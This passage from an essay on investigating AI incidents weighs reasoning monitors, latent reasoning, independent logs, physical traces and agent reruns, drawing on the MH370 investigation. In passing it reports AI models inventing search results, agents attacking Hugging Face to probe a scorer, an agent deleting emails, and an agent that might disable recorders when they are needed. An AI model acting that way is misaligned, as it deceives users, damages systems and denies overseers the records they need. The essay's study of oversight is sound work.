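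The essay argues that such a monitor would not be enough for an investigation, and credits this part of the argument mainly to Rohin Shah. Suppose the monitor correctly answered every yes-or-no question about a model. If an investigator listed eight possible motives and exactly one was right, they could find it in three questions by halving the list each time. But if the real motive were not on the list, the answers would only rule out wrong ones.

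Real motives can be hard to guess. Few people would have thought to ask whether Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results because it suspected that text had been planted, or whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to understand a scorer.

As of late 2026, investigators can still read the reasoning of many leading models, but often only under conditions the developer sets, as in the Hugging Face investigation. Some large developers have begun to monitor what their coding agents do inside the company. This makes someone more likely to notice a harmful act, but whether outsiders can examine it still depends on the company.

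A model's written reasoning may not stay readable. Training may favour abbreviations that only the model can understand, or developers may adopt latent reasoning, in which a model works through a problem using internal numbers instead of words.

These losses differ in the same way as the two air disasters. If a company stores the reasoning but keeps it private, a court or regulator might still obtain it. With latent reasoning, there would be no text to obtain, so researchers would have to develop other ways to form hypotheses. Stored internal numbers might help one day, but the tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested gave no advantage over the transcript.

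### Is attribution nearly impossible?

Investigators who lose the decisive log often still have a reasonable chance of finding the cause, because they can look for observations they don't yet have. But if they have only the remaining records, and those records would be the same whether the system acted on purpose or malfunctioned, they cannot determine the cause.

The best source is a channel that does not depend on the lost one. Military radar could follow MH370 without its transponder because it detects echoes from the aircraft's body. In the care robot's case, the home's internet router might have recorded an outside connection at the moment of the swing, or a neighbour's doorbell camera might have picked up the son's words.

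Two channels are independent only if they don't fail for the same reason. Suppose each of two recorders fails by itself in 1% of incidents. If those failures are independent, both recorders fail in only 0.01%. If they also share a power supply that fails in 0.5% of incidents, investigators lose both about 50 times as often. An intruder or AI agent with access to both recorders is also a common cause of failure, and may disable them just when the records are needed.

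Physical traces are harder to erase. If a technician opens the robot's arm and finds a corroded connector, malfunction becomes a more likely explanation. How much more likely depends on how often healthy arms also have corroded connectors.

The debris from MH370 shows both the value and the limits of such traces. The official report lists 27 significant pieces, three of which definitely came from the aircraft. French analysts examined the first piece, a control surface from the right wing, and hypothesised that it had probably been deflected at impact. A piece of the neighbouring flap, found much later, had matching damage. The investigators concluded from the two pieces that the flap had probably been retracted and the control surface close to neutral.

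The new piece of debris changed the conclusion because it was a new observation, but it concerned only the last moments of the flight. Antena 3's *Acum 12 ani, avionul MH370 a dispărut fără urmă* describes an analysis of ocean currents and debris that narrowed the likely crash site to between 28.3 and 33.2 degrees south. That might help someone find the recorders, but the debris can't show who turned the aircraft around seven hours earlier.

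AI systems have an advantage over aircraft because investigators can run the same software again. In the case of the deleted emails, suppose someone had kept the transcript and the exact version of the model. Investigators could repeat the compaction 100 times and might find that the summary omits the instruction in 40 of them. They might also find that the agent deletes emails in half the runs without the instruction and in 2% of those with it. In 1,000 sessions, there would then be 200 deletions among the 400 without the instruction and 12 among the 600 with it. A lost instruction would therefore explain about 94% of deletions.

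That result would be useful when the decisive record is gone, but it only estimates what usually happens, and this session could be one of the other 6%. Even with the stored messages and files, a faithful rerun may not be possible if the agent was using live services, such as an inbox that has since changed. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests having a language model simulate the services' replies, which adds another possible source of error.

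A rerun also requires the system itself, and OpenAI had deactivated the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Storing such a model securely, without letting it act, would keep a rerun possible, but it would also mean protecting a dangerous system from theft.
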